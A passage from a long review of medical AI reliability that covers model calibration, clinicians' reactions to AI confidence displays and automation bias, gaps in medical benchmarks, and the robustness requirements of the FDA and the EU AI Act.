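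Rescaling worked better. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which is related to temperature scaling and fits a logistic curve to the scores. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the average ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.42 to 0.04. But Platt scaling also keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC. Changing the order requires new information. When the researchers added a measure of whether each answer was grounded in the image, the AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 points.

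Training can also supply that information, but the gains may not carry over well to other collections of questions. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained the medical model MedGemma-4B on questions with the image blacked out or the options altered, so that its confidence would fall when evidence was missing. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 on new questions from the collection used in training, and from 0.53 to 0.64 on a second collection. On the hardest collection, where the model was right less than a quarter of the time, it reached only 0.51, and no other method did better.

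Researchers disagree about whether medical training makes a model's confidence less reliable. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* that it can, because the medical model LLaVA-Med had an average ECE of 0.44, compared with 0.33 and 0.28 for two general-purpose models. But another medical model in the same study had the lowest ECE of all, at 0.26. Du and colleagues then challenged LLaVA-Med's answers and had a second model reassess its confidence. This cut its ECE to 0.26 and raised its AUROC from 0.49 to 0.55, which is still close to chance.

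*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between MedGemma-27B and Gemma-3, the general-purpose model it was developed from. Both classified patches of bowel tissue under the same prompt. MedGemma gave 96% of patches the same confidence, and its AUROC was 0.50 on one collection and 0.53 on another. Gemma-3 reached 0.70. However, MedGemma's stated confidence became useful for choosing which patches to refer when the prompt was organized differently, so training is not the whole explanation. The researchers had chosen the original prompt because it gave the best classifications in a pilot test, without looking at the confidence. Agreement between MedGemma's answers to five versions of the prompt was also useful for referral.

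### Are the strongest models better calibrated?

Most of these studies used small or older models. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better calibrated than GPT-4o, but comparisons that cover many leading models come mainly from outside medicine.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but the researchers rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The difference between these two is tiny, because both had a Brier score of 0.103 to three decimal places.

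A human volunteer is a clearer example of how accuracy can differ from the quality of confidence estimates. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost as good as Gemini's. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was newer than some models that did much better.

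Larger models generally had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same company, and GPT-5 did better at its standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at its low one (0.141). But in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which used 300 questions about future events, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had an ECE of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. The two models had similar accuracy. A hospital therefore cannot assume that paying for more reasoning will make a model's stated confidence more reliable.

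## Clinicians shown a model's reliability: does it improve their decisions?

A confidence score that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones may still not help patients, because in most hospitals a clinician makes the final decision and may ignore the score, misread it or trust it too much. Proposals for safer medical AI often assume that clinicians will use the score well. Kelly (2026), for example, argues in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* that a well-calibrated model gives clinicians a clear sense of when they can rely on its confidence. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people AI advice with and without information about its reliability.

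### Five ways of describing the same AI

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for physicians from an experiment with 272 people. They report that showing the AI's accuracy on similar past cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. They add that the similar-case figure was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

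Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), who give the detailed results in *Beyond Predictions*, recruited US adults rather than physicians, using Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In a non-medical task, participants saw facts about a Californian, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and after each case they learned whether they had been right.

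The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. For four of these errors, its confidence score and its accuracy on similar cases were both below its overall accuracy of 80%, so they gave a useful warning. For the other four, both figures were misleadingly high. The last two columns of the table compare the odds of accepting a wrong answer with the odds among people who saw only the AI's answer.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of accepting an error with a high figure | Odds of accepting an error with a low figure |
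|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

People were more willing to follow the AI when they knew it was right 80% of the time, but they couldn't use that overall figure to tell which answers to doubt. They could use the figure for similar cases to do this, and a plain confidence score worked at least as well.

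When the AI was wrong and the similar-case figure was high, people who saw that figure were more likely to accept the error than people who saw only the answer. They were less likely to accept it than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant. The claim about confident errors is therefore not supported as stated. The figure helped with the other four errors, where it was low, and it made people more willing to accept the AI's correct answers.

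Even the overall benefit is uncertain. The group without AI took part separately, so participants were randomly assigned only among the four groups with AI. Among these, people who saw the similar-case figure scored 2.5 points higher than people who saw only the answer. With about 55 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

Physicians can check an AI's answer against their own knowledge, but they rarely learn within seconds whether they were right. This delay matters if, as Gurney and colleagues think, people learn how far to trust a system more through exposure to it than through explanation. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

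Some physicians also largely ignore AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who got a case wrong switched to the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time. In an earlier study, members of the public who classified art by period switched to the AI's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong.

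### Clinicians misled by wrong suggestions

Radiologists can be much easier to sway than those dermatologists. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists for automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

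The 11 least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the five most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the radiologists would have done without one.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the AI. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, so the study measured how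 AI errors affected readers but not how often patients would be harmed.

The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms, on which the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. The product showed a score only for regions that reached 10 out of 100, so when it missed a cancer, readers saw no score that could have prompted them to look again.

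Explanations have not solved the problem either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. Half also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

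| AI advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Some of the flaws should have been easy to spot. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia.

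### Trials that showed clinicians the uncertainty

As another safeguard, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is in each output (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). Lester, Rowell and colleagues tested such a display in a randomized trial (*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, 2025). Thirty US pharmacists checked whether photographs of pills matched the prescription, doing 100 checks with AI and 100 without. Half saw only the AI's assessment of whether the pills matched in colour, shape and markings. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions from Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

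| Situation | Checks per pharmacist | No AI | AI only | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI approves | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice to approve a wrong drug. Their evidence is two checks per pharmacist, or 30 decisions in each group. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty histogram made 25 correct decisions, and those who didn't made 23. When the AI rejected the right drug, pharmacists with the histogram overruled it more often than those without, so it may have helped them spot some doubtful advice. But in the other three situations they rejected more prescriptions, including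 correct ones that the AI had approved, which suggests that the histogram also made them more cautious in general.

That caution also leads pharmacists to reject more correct prescriptions. Suppose a pharmacy fills 1,200 prescriptions a week, 18 of them with the wrong drug, and the AI's advice is always right. At the rates in the trial, pharmacists who saw the histogram would reject about 70 correct prescriptions a week, compared with about nine for pharmacists who saw only the AI's advice. They would catch slightly less than one extra wrong drug a week. Lester and colleagues consider extra checks preferable to giving a patient the wrong medicine, and a pharmacy might well agree, but it would want better evidence than a trial with 15 people in each group before taking on about 60 extra rechecks a week.

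In a smaller experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 health professionals diagnosed breast cancer with an AI. High confidence scores increased their trust but made them rely on the AI too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with it. The researchers changed the display during the session instead of randomly assigning people to different displays, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results.

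Physicians may misjudge an AI even when told how accurate it is. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (*AI adoption by human experts*, 2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and estimated the probability again. The researchers randomly presented the result as either an AI prediction or a urine dipstick, a test that physicians use routinely, and stated the same accuracy for both. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third largely ignored the AI.

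The physicians who did use the AI gave too little weight to its negative results. For a test with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity, the published figures for one dipstick test, a positive result raises a 50% probability of infection to 66%, while a negative result lowers it to 25%, so a negative result should change a physician's estimate more. The physicians took this into account with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

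The physicians also counted some evidence twice. In some cases the AI's prediction already took the dipstick result into account, and the researchers told them so. The physicians still responded to the two results almost as strongly as if the results had been independent.

UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a larger planned trial of displayed uncertainty, which had not begun recruiting as of May 2026. About 100 clinicians will see AI predictions with or without 95% confidence intervals, and half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading.

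### When the AI answers in prose

People judge the reliability of a language model's answer partly by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

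The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers were worded as uncertain. This made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The method is limited by how well the internal confidence predicts correctness, which on medical questions varies widely between models and specialties.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Persuasive explanations made members of the public more likely to trust the AI, whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training but did not disappear.

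*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial with physicians. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

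Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot separate their effects, but the income experiment suggests that the benchmark figure contributed little. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the warnings could flag far more errors than they would in normal use.

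### Showing the number or routing the case

A hospital can instead hide the number from clinicians and have software compare it with a threshold to decide which cases they see, as the Dutch screening rule does with mammograms. Clinicians then don't have to interpret a probability, and the hospital can test the threshold on past cases before relying on it. But no clinician sees a case that the model gets wrong without flagging it as uncertain, and the threshold may stop working when the scanner or the patients change.

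Showing clinicians the model's confidence keeps them on every case, but whether this is safer depends on how often they overrule right answers. Model C, from the earlier three-model example, gives 800 of its 1,000 answers with high confidence, and 16 of those are wrong. If the hospital routes cases by confidence, no clinician reviews those 800 answers and all 16 errors stand. If clinicians see every case and catch half of those errors, they must wrongly overrule fewer than eight of the 784 right answers, or about 1%, to reduce the total number of errors. The pharmacists who saw the histogram overruled 5.9% of the AI's correct approvals. In a pharmacy that usually means a recheck, but a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis may treat the wrong disease. Clinicians could introduce more errors than they catch and still make patients safer if the errors they catch are much more dangerous.

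Huang and colleagues suggest two other designs. The AI could combine all the test results into one recommendation without showing them separately, which would prevent physicians from counting any result twice but make the advice harder to explain. Or it could give physicians only information they do not already have, but they would then need training to combine it with what they know.

Kelly wants models to show their uncertainty and to refer cases to a human when it is high. The traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues is a compromise, because the physician still decides every case but the colour shows which recommendations need the closest check. None of these trials directly compared showing clinicians the uncertainty with referring only uncertain cases to them. To do so, researchers would need to give one group of clinicians every case with its score and another group only the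 cases that scored below a threshold, then count the errors among all patients, including those no clinician saw.

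## What current benchmarks, reporting guidelines and regulators require

Researchers looking for weaknesses ran most of the tests described so far. A hospital choosing a product usually has to rely on the developer's results, which often leave out robustness and uncertainty. Developers choose what to measure partly based on what the standard benchmarks contain and what journals and regulators ask for.

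### What benchmarks leave out

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) introduced MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria for judging medical benchmarks. Three researchers used it to rate 53 benchmarks for language models, working from the published papers, code and websites. They found that 50 (94%) had no test of robustness, such as altered questions, and 51 (96%) had no test of how well a model handles uncertainty.

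These figures cover only benchmarks, and a model may have been tested in other ways. Anyone can alter the questions in an existing benchmark, as Bedi and colleagues did with MedQA. The count also predates some benchmarks built to test robustness or uncertainty, including CLEAR and MedFM-Robust. But a developer who runs a typical benchmark as supplied will learn nothing about either property. The score may also be too high, because 49 of the 53 benchmarks had no safeguards against models having seen the questions during training.

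Developers of foundation models have done somewhat more. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined over 50 such models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, offered for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets. This is weak evidence because it is usually unclear how the datasets differ. A model could perform similarly on two datasets from the same make of scanner but differently on data from another make. Developers had tested only 5.9% of the models on shifted data and 9.8% on data from external sites. The percentages fit a total of 51 models, so these would be three and five models respectively.

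*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Nature Medicine, 2026) addresses a different complaint, that exam questions do not resemble clinical work. It describes 121 tasks, checked by 29 clinicians, that range from suggesting diagnoses to assigning billing codes. MedHELM's 37 benchmarks cover all 22 groups of tasks, but 15 groups have only one benchmark each. Fourteen of the datasets are private, partly to keep them out of models' training data. Of the nine models tested, all from 2024 and early 2025, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini ranked highest, each winning 66% of head-to-head comparisons.

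MedHELM acknowledges that it did not systematically assess calibration or uncertainty, which it calls crucial for clinical use. What it calls robustness tests examined its own grading method. Three language models grade the free-text answers, and the tests checked whether the grades held up when the reference answers were flawed or the graders changed. A hospital could use MedHELM to see which model writes better clinical notes, but not to decide which notes a doctor should check.

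### Deriving the tests from the task

"Robustness" covers too many properties to test them all. Xian and colleagues list more than a dozen kinds, including robustness to different makes of scanner, to changes in how common a disease is, and to deliberate attacks. They propose first writing a specification of the task that lists the conditions the model is likely to encounter in use and must handle. Developing a few measurable tests for each condition is the next step.

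One of their examples is a chatbot that helps patients choose over-the-counter medicines. The left column of the table lists some items from the chatbot's specification, and the right column illustrates tests that could follow from them.

| Item in the specification | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases and typing errors | Misspell a drug's name and check that the advice stays the same |
| Partly missing patient information | Leave out the patient's age and check that the chatbot asks for it or declines |
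| Adverse drug interactions | Add a second drug that interacts with the first and check that the advice changes |
| Limited authority to prescribe | Request a prescription drug and check that the chatbot refuses |
| Non-existent drugs | Invent a drug and check that the chatbot does not recommend a dose |

The right response differs from row to row, so a single score for how little the answers change would be misleading. Many existing tests have this problem because they randomly change up to a fixed number of characters in a text. Changing three letters turns hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, into hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. A model that gave the same advice for both would look robust when it had confused two drugs.

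A specification covers only the problems its writers thought of, and a developer has a reason to keep the list short. Xian and colleagues therefore want the wider research community to back each list. Even a short list is useful to a buyer, though. Their second example, a specification for a tool that drafts reports on MRI scans, covers scanners from the four largest manufacturers, so a hospital with a scanner from another manufacturer would know it had to run its own test. Neither example sets a pass mark, so someone would still have to choose one.

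### What the reporting guideline asks for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for research papers about prediction models. Researchers should explain how they evaluated performance, including discrimination and calibration, and give confidence intervals for the results, including those for important subgroups. They should also report any differences between hospitals that they examined. The confidence intervals show how uncertain the estimates of the model's average performance are, but not whether the model's confidence in a particular answer is useful.

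TRIPOD+AI is guidance on reporting, so a paper can follow it fully and still describe a badly calibrated model. Authors also don't always follow it. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 studies published in 2025 and found that only 28 (30.8%) reported calibration and only 21 (23%) had checked it on patients from outside the development data. None of the 91 fully satisfied the six areas its reviewers assessed, which they drew from TRIPOD+AI and a similar checklist for imaging papers. Calibration was one of the six, so most of the studies fell short on that alone.

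The same review found external validation in 75.8% of studies, compared with 15.9% in the review of Alzheimer's studies that Chen and colleagues cite. The improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Sulaimanov and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned at least one of a few terms, including "external validation" and "generalizability", which favoured studies that had paid attention to the problem.

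### US guidance and law

United States law requires most riskier medical devices to have authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. The FDA's guidance documents explain what it would like to see in an application, but they "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to FDA wording quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. Ignoring the guidance may still be unwise, because the FDA decides whether a company's evidence is good enough.

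The guidance most directly relevant to robustness is a draft the FDA issued in January 2025. According to the agency's Federal Register notice, the draft recommends what companies should submit for devices with AI functions and how they should design and develop those devices. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA's expectations in the draft include that developers validate performance across representative populations and monitor it after sale for problems such as drift, a gradual change in the data or in the model's performance.

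The draft had probably not become final by late 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* includes the final version on its "B-list" of documents the FDA intends to publish "as resources permit". In October 2026 the FDA named AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. A related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final, though it too is advisory. It covers plans in which a company describes in advance how it will modify a model and test the modified version.

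For generative AI, which includes language models, the FDA is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper seeking views on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. It proposes ranking devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from a business federation, supports this approach and says the FDA should use it to decide how much evidence a device needs. If it were applied to mammography, an AI that clears women without a radiologist would need stronger evidence than one that advises a radiologist, even if both used the same model.

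Hospitals also use predictive models built into their electronic record systems. One of these, the Epic sepsis model, was widely used before it had been tested independently. The US rule HTI-1 covers such software, but Xian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it deals mainly with disclosure and lacks detailed requirements for robustness.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their working life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. Medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale.

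The article does not mention calibration or uncertainty. Model B in the earlier three-model example is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence, and its provider could meet the duty to declare its accuracy by printing "90%" in the instructions. The article also does not specify what level of robustness is appropriate. Xian and colleagues find the Act too short on detail to guide testing in a particular field of medicine, so technical standards would have to supply that detail.

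The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Under either schedule, Article 15 did not yet bind device makers in December 2026.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 cases and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model that fails on one case in 100 has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 cases without a failure. After n cases with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

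1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This is the formula used earlier for cleared mammograms, with 95% confidence instead of 99%.

| Cases tested, none failed | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit for all patients together may not hold for each group. If the 300 cases came equally from six hospitals, the failure rate at any one hospital could be as high as 5.8%, because each would supply only 50 cases. To show that the rate is below 1% at every hospital, the developer would need 299 cases without a failure at each, or about 1,800 in all. A single failure at one hospital would raise the number needed there to 473. Lin and colleagues want radiology benchmarks to report results by subgroup as well as across sites and scanners. Splitting each hospital's patients into four age groups would raise the total to about 7,200.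 With 24 limits at 95% confidence, about one could be too low by chance.

Only cases in which the failure could have happened count towards the total. For missed cancers, those are the women with cancer. If screening finds seven cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 300 cases takes about 43,000 mammograms. The cases must also be independent. Thirty altered copies of each of ten patients' photographs make 300 images but only ten independent cases. PANDA-PLUS-Bench has 2,770 patches of prostate tissue from nine patients. The limit also applies only to patients and equipment like those in the test, however large the sample.

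### Can a benchmark justify using a model?

Some researchers think no benchmark result, however large the test, is enough to justify putting a model into use. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that benchmarks should only identify candidates for further study. They point out that many models with top benchmark scores have done badly on seemingly closely related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought real clinical benefits. They call for more prospective studies, which follow a model's performance on new patients, and for policies that reward such work. Another version of the abstract, titled *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, makes the milder claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about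 readiness.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, although they were not answering that paper and agree that benchmarks are not sufficient. They attribute the failures to unstated assumptions about how people will use a model, some of which a better benchmark could test. Their main example is a randomized trial in which people consulted language models about medical scenarios. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given all the facts in a single message, but people who used the models identified it 34% of the time, no more often than people who didn't use them.

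| How the model was used | Accuracy | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One complete message written by a doctor | 95% | – |
| One message written by a patient | 83% | 12 |
| A conversation over several messages | 64% | 19 |
| A person decides after talking to the model | 34% | 30 |

A benchmark with patients' own messages and full conversations could have revealed the first 31 points of the fall. The other 30 depend on what people do with the advice, which only a study with people can measure. The split is rough because it comes from one trial, the sizes of the first two steps depend on the order in which the researchers took them, and the last step is whatever the others left unexplained.

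The example supports Zhang and colleagues, because even the improved benchmark would have given 64%, nearly twice what people achieved with the models' help. But it suggests that their conclusion is weaker for an AI that acts alone. When software clears a mammogram, no conversation or human decision comes between its output and the result, so a test on past cases leaves out less, though it can still miss the effect of a change in scanner or patients.

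Raman and colleagues want every benchmark to come with a BenchmarkCard, a short document that states the benchmark's assumptions, such as who wrote the questions and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. A hospital would mark which assumptions hold for its own use, and would then know what it still had to test.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that researchers can use data to check whether a benchmark measures the clinical task it is supposed to represent. If scores on a benchmark reliably tracked results with patients, a high score would be some evidence that a new model was ready. Existing benchmarks have not been shown to do this, and showing it would take the kind of clinical studies that Zhang and colleagues call for. Those studies might not have to be repeated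 for every new model, however.

The FDA's change control plans already work somewhat like this. Once the agency has authorized a device and its plan, the company can release a planned update without a new application if the update passes the plan's tests. Those tests can use stored cases, so a result much like a benchmark score can be enough to put a new version into use. How safe that is depends on the evidence for the original version and on whether the stored cases still resemble the hospital's patients.
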